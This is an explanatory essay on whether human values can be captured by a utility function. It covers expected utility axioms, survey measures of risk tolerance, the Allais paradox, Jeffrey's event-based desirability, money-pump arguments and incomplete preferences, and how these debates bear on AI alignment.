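# Utility functions and human values: whether they can be specified and learned, and why the framework is disputed

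## What a utility function is and what it is asked to do

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists use them to model what people buy and which risks they take, philosophers use them to define rational choice, and AI researchers use them to give a machine a goal. All three talk about maximising U, but they often mean different things by it. This causes a good part of the argument over whether anyone could write down a utility function for human values.

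### A safe job and a risky one

In 1992 the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of Americans aged 51 to 61 and their spouses, asked respondents to imagine that they were their family's only earner and had a job that guaranteed their current income for life. It then asked whether they would move to an equally good job with an even chance of doubling that income and an even chance of cutting it by a third.

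Suppose the income is $60,000 a year. The possible outcomes are then $40,000, $60,000 and $120,000 a year for life. An outcome is the complete result of a choice, described in as much detail as the person's preferences require. Income can stand in for the complete result here only because the jobs in the question are otherwise equally good. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The risky job is a lottery with a probability of one half on $120,000 and one half on $40,000. The safe job is also a lottery, with all its probability on $60,000. A preference ranks one option above, below or level with another, and people have preferences between lotteries as well as between outcomes.

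Here are utilities for two invented respondents:

| Income for life | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $60,000 | 40 | 60 |
| $120,000 | 100 | 100 |

The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For both Ann and Ben, the risky job has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The safe job has a utility of 40 for Ann and 60 for Ben, so if they maximise expected utility, Ann moves and Ben stays.

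When real respondents refused the gamble, the interviewers reduced the possible loss to 20% and asked again. *Imputing Risk Tolerance from Survey Responses* (Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro, 2007) reports that 64.6% of the 1992 respondents still refused. For someone earning $60,000, this means turning down a gamble with an average income of $84,000. Expected utility theory can account for these refusals if utility flattens enough as income rises that the possible loss outweighs the possible gain.

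Kimball and colleagues also turned the answers into numbers. Write W for present income and π for the fraction of it at risk. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the risky job when

0.5 U(2W) + 0.5 U((1 − π)W) ≥ U(W).

They then assumed a family of curves with one adjustable number, U(W) = W^(1 − 1/θ) / (1 − 1/θ), where θ is the person's tolerance for risk. At θ = 0.5 the formula reduces to U(W) = −1/W. If present income is 1, the safe job has a utility of −1. The risky job with a possible cut of a third has a utility of 0.5 × (−1/2) + 0.5 × (−3/2), which is also −1, so a person with that θ is indifferent between the two jobs. If the curve has the assumed shape, anyone who accepts a possible cut of a fifth but declines a third must have a θ between 0.27 and 0.50, so two yes-or-no answers are enough to put bounds on a person's utility function.

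### Ranking outcomes and weighing gambles

Ann and Ben rank the three incomes in the same order but disagree about the job. If only the order mattered, any numbers that preserved it would work. A scale that records only order is called ordinal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares such a scale to the one geologists use for hardness, where topaz scores 8 and talc 1 because topaz scratches talc, but the size of the seven-point gap has no meaning.

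Representing choices between gambles takes more than an ordinal scale. Squaring Ben's utilities gives 0, 3,600 and 10,000. The order is the same, but the risky job now averages 5,000 against 3,600 for the safe one, so Ben should move. The squared numbers therefore no longer represent his preferences. The only changes that preserve every choice between gambles are multiplying all the utilities by one positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

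Such a conversion preserves the ratios between differences, as Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*. Ben's gain in utility from $40,000 to $60,000 is one and a half times his gain from $60,000 to $120,000 in any units. Economists call a function with this property cardinal. Its zero and unit are still arbitrary, and neither Ann's preferences nor Ben's determine how to convert between their two scales, so the table gives no reason to think that Ben gets more out of $60,000 than Ann does.

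The numbers also depend on what counts as one outcome. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak retells Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and staying at home to Rome, because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he does not want to be a coward. These preferences form a circle, so no three numbers can represent them. If staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, the circle disappears and his preferences look quite sensible.

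If this repair lets a theorist split outcomes without limit, the theorist can fit a utility function to any behaviour, and saying that someone has one becomes uninformative. Buchak sets out rival limits. Broome would allow a split only where it is rational to care about the difference, while James Dreier would allow one wherever the person does care. Dreier's rule, which describes outcomes as finely as the person's preferences require, keeps the theorist's own standards out of the description, but it requires the theorist to know a good deal about the person beforehand.

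The job survey had a version of this problem. A respondent who declines the new job may dislike the risk or may want to stay where they are. From 1998, interviewers therefore asked respondents to imagine that a doctor had told them to move because of allergies, and that they had to choose between two new jobs. Kimball and colleagues estimate that the original wording had lowered measured risk tolerance by 11%. They treat the difference as bias, though someone who values staying where they are might count that as part of the outcome.

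### What the numbers do not measure

Utility theory began by distinguishing the utility of money from its amount. Blaise Pascal had valued a gamble at its average payout. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli asked whether a very poor man would value a lottery ticket at ten thousand ducats if it had equal chances of paying twenty thousand or nothing. Bernoulli thought a rich man would be wise to pay nine thousand for the ticket but a poor man would not, and he proposed averaging the logarithm of a person's wealth across the possible outcomes instead of the wealth itself. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a result that didn't require everyone to have the same utility function. If a person's preferences between lotteries obey certain axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value puts the lotteries in the person's order of preference.

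Utility in the modern sense represents preferences, not pleasure, although the word once meant something close to pleasure. Jeremy Bentham, whom Broome (1991) quotes in *Utility*, applied it to whatever tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". In the modern sense, a parent who would die to save a child gives the child's survival the higher utility, even if the parent doesn't expect to enjoy it. A utility function can represent selfish, generous or spiteful preferences if they are orderly enough, so utility does not by itself measure moral worth either. Broome does read utility as a measure of how good outcomes objectively are. That reading is consistent with the mathematics, but it requires an added premise about goodness.

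Utility is harder to distinguish from a person's own wellbeing. Suppose a day is good for you in proportion to the hours you spend thinking about philosophy. If utility measured wellbeing, one hour for certain would be as good for you as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds this implausible, since the risk might itself be bad for you. Kenneth Arrow had pointed out in 1951 that one could square the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale and describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. The usual scale is convenient for describing gambles, but that doesn't give it ethical standing. John Harsanyi disagreed, arguing that these utilities express how much importance people attach to their various needs. Broome thinks that argument depends on using one word in two senses, though he adds that Harsanyi had a better argument available. The dispute matters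 most to anyone who wants to add up utilities across people.

### Three jobs for one function

People use utility functions in three ways. An economist may use one to predict what Ben will do when he gets a real offer. An adviser may use one to tell Ben what he ought to do, given his aims, when the options are too complicated to judge unaided. An engineer or a government may use one as the goal for a machine or a policy to pursue. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that most work on aligning AI with human values assumes two or more of these uses together, and they dispute each one. A reader can accept one use and reject the others.

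A utility function built from Ben's answers to the job questions may serve an adviser well but predict Ben's behavior badly. Barsky and colleagues (1997), in *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity*, found that people whose answers showed more tolerance for risk were more likely to smoke, drink, go without insurance and hold stocks. But measured risk tolerance explained only a small fraction of the variation in these behaviors.

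A utility function that predicts choices well does not necessarily give good advice either. The philosopher Frederic Schick describes a surgeon operating on a man who is a heinous murderer. The surgeon feels differently about "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives", though both describe the same event. Predicting what the surgeon will do requires a separate utility for each description, but someone assessing the surgeon may well insist on a single utility for both. José Luis Bermúdez builds on cases like this to argue that no single version of decision theory can guide action, assess choices and explain behaviour at once. He also argues that no version can do even one of these, because each depends on the others. Buchak (2009), in a review of Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, finds the first claim mostly convincing and doubts the second. An assessor can fault how someone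 framed a decision even if that person had no means of deliberating about the framing, so a theory can assess choices without also guiding action. That seems right, and it leaves room for different utility functions for different purposes.

Scholars also disagree about what a utility is. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that philosophers usually treat utilities as real features of a mind, while economists usually treat them as a mere representation of preferences. Okasha favours the philosophers' reading for describing behaviour, but not for saying how people ought to choose.

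A utility function most needs to be complete when it is used as a goal, because anything it omits is then ignored. Ben's function covers only income, which did no harm in a survey that described the jobs as equally good. A machine that used it to choose his actual jobs would accept any amount of tedium, commuting or danger for a slightly higher salary. Recommender systems, which pick what to show people online, are a real example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many of them select the item a user is most likely to engage with, on the presumption that this is also the item the user finds most rewarding. Such a system can predict clicks very accurately even if that presumption is false. A similar problem arises in public policy, where Arrow warned that if von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities settled who gets what, people's tastes for gambling would govern the distribution of income.

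### Three questions

Before anyone relies on a utility function for a real person, they need to know whether one can represent that person's preferences. The job survey could not test this. Its answer categories cover every possible value of θ, so it assigned every respondent a range of θ, including any whose preferences no utility function could represent. A test would need more choices, arranged so that some patterns of answers would rule out a utility function.

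Even if people do have such functions, recovering them from their answers may be difficult. Among the 693 people who answered the job questions in both 1992 and 1994, the correlation between the two years' answers was only 0.27, and almost half of the respondents changed category. Kimball and colleagues assumed that true preferences stay fixed and attributed the changes to error, though the answers alone cannot show whether a respondent made an error or changed preferences. On that assumption, most of the apparent variation between people disappeared, with the standard deviation of risk tolerance, on a logarithmic scale, falling from 1.76 to 0.73.

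The recovered function may not capture what the person values. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether the life of an ascetic monk contains more good than the life of a happy libertine, and allows that there may be no answer, but a utility function has to give one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so even a complete and accurate list of preferences leaves out the reasons and values behind them.

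## How preferences are turned into numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the main reason to think a person could have a utility function. Its proof shows how to build the function from the person's preferences between lotteries. People still disagree about what the resulting numbers mean.

### Four axioms

The theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and every lottery over them, including lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. It assumes that only the final chances matter, so that a half chance of a half chance of a prize counts as a quarter chance. The person's preferences must then obey four axioms, which Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, take one by one:

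1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if A is the best of three lotteries and C the worst, there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between having B and having a p chance of A with C otherwise.
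4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

Continuity may be more plausible than it looks. Many people think that no probability would make them accept a gamble between losing their life and gaining $10, but as Steele and Stefánsson point out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a tiny chance of death. Independence rests on the idea that if two lotteries give the same prize with the same probability, that prize is no reason to choose one over the other. The next section covers whether a rational person has to obey these axioms. For now, suppose that Ann, from the job survey example, does.

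### Three holidays

In an example that Steele and Stefánsson use, Ann has won a holiday and prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam, the worst outcome, gets a utility of 0, and Cardiff, the best, gets 1. Bangkok's utility is found by offering Ann a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and Bangkok when p is close to 0. By continuity, she is indifferent at some value of p in between, and that value is Bangkok's utility. Survey researchers ask the same question and call it the standard gamble. If Ann is indifferent at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she instead gives up Bangkok for a lottery with a 5% chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is barely better than Amsterdam by her standards.

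We can use this one answer to predict choices Ann has never faced. Suppose she must choose between two tickets. The first gives a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam, so its expected utility is 0.6. The second gives a 90% chance of Bangkok and a 10% chance of Amsterdam, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Ann should take the second because its expected utility is higher.

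The axioms explain why averaging gives the right answer. Ann is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, so independence lets her swap one for the other inside the second ticket. That ticket then gives a 67.5% chance of Cardiff and a 32.5% chance of Amsterdam. Both tickets now involve the same two cities, and she prefers the one with the better chance of Cardiff. The same substitution reduces a lottery with any number of outcomes to some chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. On this scale, that chance is the lottery's expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function obeys all four axioms.

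### Why the scale can only stretch and shift

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must be at 4, still three quarters of the way up. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. The two tickets now score 3.4 and 3.7, so Ann still takes the second. The gap between them has grown from 0.075 to 0.3, but only because the units are smaller.

Squaring Ben's utilities changed his decision about the job, and there is a short proof that every rescaling other than a positive linear one fails for someone. Let v be any function whose expected value puts all the lotteries in the person's order, and let u be the function built from the 0-to-1 scale. The person is indifferent between an outcome x and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability u(x), so v must value the two equally:

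v(x) = u(x) v(best) + (1 − u(x)) v(worst)

Rearranged, this is

v(x) = [v(best) − v(worst)] u(x) + v(worst).

The bracket is a positive number because the person prefers the best outcome to the worst. Since v(worst) is a constant, v is u multiplied by a positive number, with a constant added.

Even if Ann and Ben gave the same answer to every question about every lottery, we still could not compare their utility scales.

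### A summary or a cause

Ann takes the second ticket, which has the higher expected utility, but it doesn't follow that she takes it because of its utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing that it is legitimate to average. On one reading, utility is nothing more than that, and the numbers only summarise Ann's preferences. Saying that she chose the ticket for its utility would then restate her preferences without explaining them.

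This reading goes with revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists and equates a person's preferences with what they choose or would choose. It makes few claims about the mind. It also makes completeness easy to satisfy, because a person who has to choose always ends up choosing something. Another argument for it is that the scale is unique only if Ann averages utilities, and someone could describe the same choices with a different rule and different numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg with a version of this argument, in which a theorist who can represent people as maximising expected utility can also represent them as failing to maximise it, by attributing stranger beliefs to them. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that Ann really has the utilities in the standard version.

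Most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains a choice. An official who must decide between making two more people literate and letting two more people live to sixty will pick one, but may have no view about which is better. A theory that equates preference with choice can't distinguish picking an option from judging it better. Dietrich and List's *Mentalism Versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016) defends the philosophers' view for economics. They hold that preferences and beliefs are real in the way that electrons are. Nobody observes them directly, but the best theories of behaviour refer to them. They don't think this commits economists to explaining choices by brain processes.

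In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran reverses the orthodox order. He takes probabilities and utilities as given and derives from them what a person should prefer, though he doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox approach.

The prediction about Ann's tickets gives the philosophers' reading some support. A summary of her past choices would imply nothing about a ticket she has never seen, so predicting her choice requires assuming that something about her stays the same from one question to the next. A defender of revealed preference can call that a stable disposition to choose, and for many economic purposes it doesn't matter which name is right. It matters more when someone asks what besides choices could count as evidence about a utility function, such as what Ann says about her reasons or how long she hesitates.

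### A function for any behaviour

The theorem's test is easier to pass than it seems, because any agent can be described as maximising some utility function. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, constructs such a function from a list of what the agent would do after every possible history of the universe. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises U because it scores 1 at every step, and an agent that behaved differently would score less. The construction works for a robot that only twitches, and for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A.

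These systems maximise a utility function but don't seem to have goals. Shah, writing about advanced AI, concluded that an observer can't infer that a system has goals from the fact that some utility function fits it. He explains that the construction works because it involves no lotteries. Its outcomes are entire histories, and in a deterministic world an observer who sees the robot produce one history can rank that history above the ones it passed up. Without lotteries, the continuity and independence axioms have nothing to constrain. The theorem can be more restrictive if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, but people care about more than snapshots. They may care, for instance, whether someone earned a prize or stole it.

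Fernandez (2019) replies in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that the argument is technically sound but misses a connection between obeying the axioms and having goals. Grace (2021) does not deny that the construction works either, but argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the case for obeying the axioms may discourage some kinds of behaviour that it still permits.

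Sotala had earlier made the same complaint about utility functions for people in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010). He granted that an "insanely complex utility function" could in principle model a person's preferences. But there are infinitely many ways to model preferences, and he wanted the one that was most useful and least likely to mislead. He quoted the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who had objected in 1995 that utility theories leave out where utilities come from, why they change, and what happens while a person deliberates.

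Sotala's alternative was decision field theory, a psychological model published by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend in 1993. Suppose option A gains 200 units of utility if one event happens and loses 200 if another does, while option B loses 500 in the first case and gains 500 in the second. If the events are equally likely, both options have an expected utility of zero, so expected utility theory ranks them equally. In decision field theory, the person's attention moves back and forth between the events, and they lean toward A when considering the first and toward B when considering the second. These leanings accumulate until one option reaches a threshold, and the person chooses it. Important decisions have a higher threshold and so take longer, and people in a hurry tend to stay with the status quo.

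Sotala had come across this model two days earlier and did not vouch for it. He also noted that it keeps payoffs fixed over time, which he thought was false of people. The model still uses utilities as inputs, so it is a poor argument for abandoning them, but it does show how much a utility function alone leaves out. When a reader objected that economists predict behaviour quite well with simple assumptions about rationality, Sotala agreed that treating people as having utility functions can sometimes be useful, as long as one remembers it is a simplification.

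Yuan was more worried about the effect on people who use the idea. In *Against utility functions* (2014) he describes people who think they know their own utility function and say bizarre things about what it implies, and he fears that some may act on it. He compares a utility function to the wave function of the universe, which applies to any quantum system but seldom helps predict things at the scale people care about. He also thinks the theorem applies to real people only if they know their probabilities and utilities exactly, calculate in time, and settle on one plan for the rest of their lives.

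Readers of Yuan's post answered parts of this well. One pointed out that an agent must calculate exactly if it consults an explicit utility function, but that the theorem doesn't require this. Another observed that a single plan can include a response to everything the person might learn, which makes planning in advance mathematically equivalent to deciding as one goes, although the number of contingencies soon becomes unmanageable. A third compared utility functions to Turing machines, the simplified computers of mathematical theory, which are a useful concept even though nobody would write ordinary software on one.

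The best answer was that the theorem rules out many preference orderings. Once Ann has ranked the three cities and placed Bangkok at 3/4, the theorem fixes how she must rank every lottery over them. If she takes the first ticket after all, no utility function over those three outcomes represents her preferences. So the theory has content when the list of outcomes is fixed in advance, but loses it when a theorist may change the list after seeing what she does.

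Some people see this generality as an advantage. One defender of utility functions told Sotala that because they can represent any computable agent, they provide a common form for comparing agents, such as a human and a machine. This is true of functions that compress behaviour. The job survey could compare thousands of people because it described each of them by a single number, θ. But Shah's method requires working out the agent's action first and then attaching the 1 to it, so comparing two functions built this way is the same as comparing two lists of actions.

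### How finely to describe an outcome

The redrawing often looks quite reasonable. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in the early 1950s that has troubled utility theory ever since. In the version that Steele and Stefánsson give, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
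| First choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take the safe lottery in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Within each choice, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so by independence it shouldn't affect which one a person prefers. Without that column, the two choices are identical, so no utilities for $0, $2,400 and $2,500 can represent this pattern. But someone who turns down a certain $2,400 and then draws ticket 1 wins nothing and has reason to regret the decision. If winning nothing with that regret counts as a separate outcome with a lower utility, the pattern is consistent with the theorem.

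This is the same repair as in the case of Maurice's holidays, and it needs the same kind of limit. Broome's limit allows the new outcome only if it is rational to care about the regret, while Dreier's allows it if the person does care. Dreier's limit is hard to apply from choices alone, because nobody can offer Ann a choice between winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without it. If her choices are the only evidence, the only sign of the regret is the pattern it was supposed to explain. So Dreier's limit works best for those who think utilities describe a real state of mind and are willing to ask her about it. Broome's limit avoids this difficulty, but it makes the utility function depend on a judgement about which concerns are rational.

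Fine descriptions also create a problem for the theorem, because it requires preferences over every lottery that the outcomes allow. If "nothing, after refusing a certain $2,400" is an outcome, Ann must have preferences about lotteries that produce it even when she had no certain $2,400 to refuse. Steele and Stefánsson raise this problem for the version of the theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954, which derives a person's probabilities as well as their utilities. In Savage's version, someone who treats "drinking lemonade in hot weather" as an outcome must also rank an act that produces it when the weather is cold. Steele and Stefánsson find it hard to see how a rational person could have preferences about such nonsensical acts. Dreier has argued that the problem is not so important.

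Other theorists would give up some fit for simplicity, and accept a new outcome only if it helps explain enough of the person's other preferences. This seems the most useful limit for prediction. It would rule out Shah's function for the twitching robot, which is as long as the behaviour it describes. Francesco Guala instead accepts that the theory can fit anyone, and treats it as a way of organising a person's desires and beliefs rather than a test they could pass or fail. That is consistent, but it means we can't learn from someone's choices whether they have a utility function.

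### Preferences over events

Each of these proposals assumes that there are complete outcomes to describe. Demski (2020) rejects that assumption in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He argues against a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that a rational agent has a utility function that computes a number from a full physical description of the universe. If people value beauty or consciousness, such a function must detect them in an arrangement of particles. Its value must also be computable, to any required precision, from a finite part of the description.

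That second condition rules out some simple preferences. For example, an agent's utility might be 10 if it ever pushes a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program that searches the history of the universe for a push will find one if it exists, but otherwise it will search forever, because no finite number of days without a push shows that there won't be one later.

Demski turns to a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed and for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem. It assigns both probability and desirability to events, such as "Ann goes to Bangkok", and an event can always divide into more detailed ones. The desirability of an event p is the average over the ways p_i in which it could come about, weighted by how likely each is if p happens:

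Des(p) = Σ Des(p_i) P(p_i | p)

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 70% chance of dry weather in Bangkok, and that a dry trip has a desirability of 0.9 and a wet one 0.4. The desirability of Bangkok is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, as before. She could divide the dry trip further, by hotel or by companion, without end. The numbers have to be consistent at every level, but they aren't derived from a bottom level of complete worlds. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about events like these.

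The button is not a problem for this approach. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never push the button, 1/4 that it will push it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start. After one day without a push, the chance that it will ever push the button falls to 1/3 and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days, they fall to 1/5 and −6. The agent can calculate all of this without inspecting an infinite history, and the results give it a good reason to push the button now.

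In a review posted under Demski's essay, Kosoy objects that this depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose the agent will push the button on the day a randomly chosen computer program halts, if it ever does. Anyone can simulate this day by day, but no algorithm can compute the probability of a push. Kosoy agrees that people's values concern things like human welfare rather than particles, but thinks Demski has only hinted at a solution, because he doesn't specify the language in which the agent describes events. Demski later said he had combined three separate points and set up a false dichotomy to illustrate them. The point about computability is the weakest of the three, and the claim that preferences can attach directly to events doesn't depend on it.

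Jeffrey's framework also avoids the nonsensical lotteries, since it covers only events that the person considers possible. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2017) extends it to facts about what could have happened, so a person who minds having missed a guaranteed $2,400 can make Allais's choices and still maximise desirability. Ranking events is also compatible with assigning utilities to complete worlds. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) starts with fully described states of the world and shows that a ranking of events fits conditional expected utility if it obeys certain axioms.

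Without complete worlds, though, the uniqueness result usually fails. Even if Ann's preferences over events obey Bolker's axioms, they may fit several pairs of probabilities and desirabilities, and these pairs can differ on whether a dry week in Bangkok is more likely than a wet one. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored the theory. James Joyce thinks uniqueness should fail here, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to reveal exactly what a person believes. He restores it by also using Ann's own judgements about which events are more likely than others.

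## Whether rational people must have a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that anyone who obeys its four axioms has a utility function, but it doesn't show what is wrong with breaking them. The usual answer is that people who break them can be exploited by a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together are certain to leave them worse off. This argument is strong against people with circular preferences, but weaker against people who cannot rank two options or who dislike risk in a way that utility functions can't represent.

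### The dean's three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with a professor in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship because it pays much more. The professor also prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean offers these three swaps in turn and takes a $20 bribe for each, so the professor ends up with the original offer and $60 less.

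A professor who knew about all three offers in advance could avoid this by reasoning backwards from the last one. The professor would pay to trade the associate contract for the full professorship, so accepting the associate contract means getting the original job back for $60. The professor prefers the assistant job to that, so he or she refuses the second swap and has paid $20 for a contract that is an improvement by the professor's own standards.

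The dean can defeat this foresight by persisting, a tactic that *Money Pump with Foresight* introduced. Suppose the dean will call on three days, whatever the professor answers, and each time offer the contract that the professor prefers to the current one. On the third day the professor will accept. On the second day, a professor who still has the full professorship will end up as an assistant after refusing or as an associate after accepting, and prefers to be an associate. The same reasoning favours accepting if the professor holds one of the other contracts. Refusing on the first day therefore leads to the associate job after two swaps, while accepting leads back to the full professorship after three. The professor prefers the full professorship, so knowingly pays $60 to return to it.

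This reasoning assumes that the professor would still trust their own rationality after making a choice that no rational person would make. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, present a pump that doesn't need this assumption. The professor could also avoid exploitation by resolving on the first day to refuse everything and keeping to that plan, but they would want to break it every time the dean called.

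Few people would defend circular preferences anyway. Maurice's circle of holidays looked sensible only once a finer description of the outcomes had removed it.

### From circles to utility functions

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that the same kind of reasoning leads to expected utility. One of his examples is a hospital administrator with $100 million who cares only about how many lives it saves. If the administrator spends $1 million on a liver transplant for one child but refuses $10,000 for hygiene training that would save a hundred patients, moving the money would save more people. An administrator who has made every such improvement will behave as if a life had a single price, apart from complications with options too large for the budget. This holds even if the administrator finds pricing lives repugnant.

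Yudkowsky claims that anyone whose choices don't fit expected utility is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy would do better in a way the person cares about and no worse in any other. He admits that his examples don't prove this, but points to a family of "coherence theorems" that he says provide the proofs.

The claim that people without a utility function can be exploited has been influential in AI safety, where it has been used to predict how advanced systems will behave. Critics object that no theorem proves it, and they seem to be right about the theorems usually cited. The results of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker show that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented numerically, but they don't address exploitation. The Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain a person's probabilities, not their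 preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky considers the real argument, concerns dominated strategies. But it assumes that the person's preferences are already complete and transitive, which is a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

Money-pump arguments can give people a reason to satisfy the axioms, but they need assumptions about how people make a series of choices. Gustafsson gives a separate argument for each axiom. The one for transitivity assumes completeness, and the one for independence assumes both. The argument for continuity assumes all the other axioms and, by Gustafsson's own account, is not quite a money pump. If the argument for completeness fails, the arguments for the other axioms lose their support too.

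### A soldier or a priest

Suppose Ann is choosing between a career in the army at $40,000 a year and a career as a priest, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, an extra $1,000 of army pay would make her prefer the army, but for many people it wouldn't. Suppose Ann is one of them. She prefers the better-paid army career to the worse-paid one, yet has no preference between either of them and the priesthood. She can't be indifferent in both comparisons, because then she would also be indifferent between the two army careers. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It suggests that her preferences are incomplete, meaning that for at least one pair of options she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

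The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to understand such a gap. Joseph Raz holds that the options can't be compared. Ruth Chang thinks they can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Broome thinks it is vague which option is better. Others hold that one career is better for Ann, or the two are exactly equal, and she doesn't know which. She could then assign probabilities to the possible rankings and maximise expected utility as usual. The small-improvement argument can't rule out that last view, since someone who suspects a large difference in an unknown direction wouldn't expect $1,000 to settle which career is better.

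If the gap is real, no single utility function represents Ann's preferences, but a set of functions can. In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that an incomplete ranking which meets the other conditions has at least one utility function that respects all its strict preferences. That function also ranks options that the person doesn't, so a theorist can collect all the functions of this kind and treat their disagreements as the person's gaps. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later proved that, given suitable forms of continuity and independence, some set of functions matches the person's preferences exactly: the person likes one lottery at least as much as another if and only if every function in the set agrees. For Ann, two functions are enough to show the idea:

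| Career | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Army, $40,000 | 60 | 40 |
| Army, $41,000 | 61 | 41 |
| Priest | 40 | 60 |
| Army chaplain | 45 | 45 |

Both functions favour the raise, but they disagree about the priesthood.

A set of utility functions determines what Ann may choose only when combined with a further rule. Suppose her options are the $40,000 army career, the priesthood and the chaplaincy. Aumann's rule forbids an option only if the same alternative ranks above it on every function. Ann may then become a chaplain, since neither the army career nor the priesthood ranks above the chaplaincy on every function. Isaac Levi's stricter rule allows only options that rank first on at least one function, so it excludes the chaplaincy. If Ann can also toss a coin between soldier and priest, Aumann's rule excludes the chaplaincy too, because the coin toss scores 50 on both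 functions, which is higher than the chaplaincy scores on either.

Gaps in people's preferences are hard to detect in experiments, because people who are required to choose will do so even when they can't compare the options. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider people who must choose between two answers from a language model, with no option to say they can't compare them. They prove that such a person will look irrational to an observer who assumes complete preferences, because the person may choose differently when shown the same pair again. The job survey has the same problem, since some respondents whose answers changed between 1992 and 1994 may never have had a settled preference.

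Repeating the question with a small bonus attached to one option would help distinguish people who are indifferent from people who can't compare the options, since anyone indifferent should choose the option with the bonus. But a careless respondent might overlook the bonus and seem unable to compare them. A better experiment would also let people postpone the choice for a small fee, which someone indifferent has no reason to pay but someone who can't compare the options might.

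### Trading across a gap

A money pump against Ann's incomplete preferences needs only two trades. She starts with the army career at $41,000, swaps it for the priesthood, and then swaps that for the army career at $40,000. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they cost her $1,000 a year.

But Ann doesn't have to make both. She can follow a rule of never taking an option that she ranks below one she has already turned down. Because she turned down the army at $41,000, she must then refuse it at $40,000, so she remains a priest.

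If she knows which offers are coming, the rule never requires her to act against a preference. She would not have made the first swap if it could lead only to options worse than her old job. So at least one later option is not worse than that job by her ranking, and the rule permits her to take it. She can't prefer a forbidden option to this one. If she did, then because the forbidden option is worse than her old job, the permitted one would by transitivity be worse than her old job too, which it is not.

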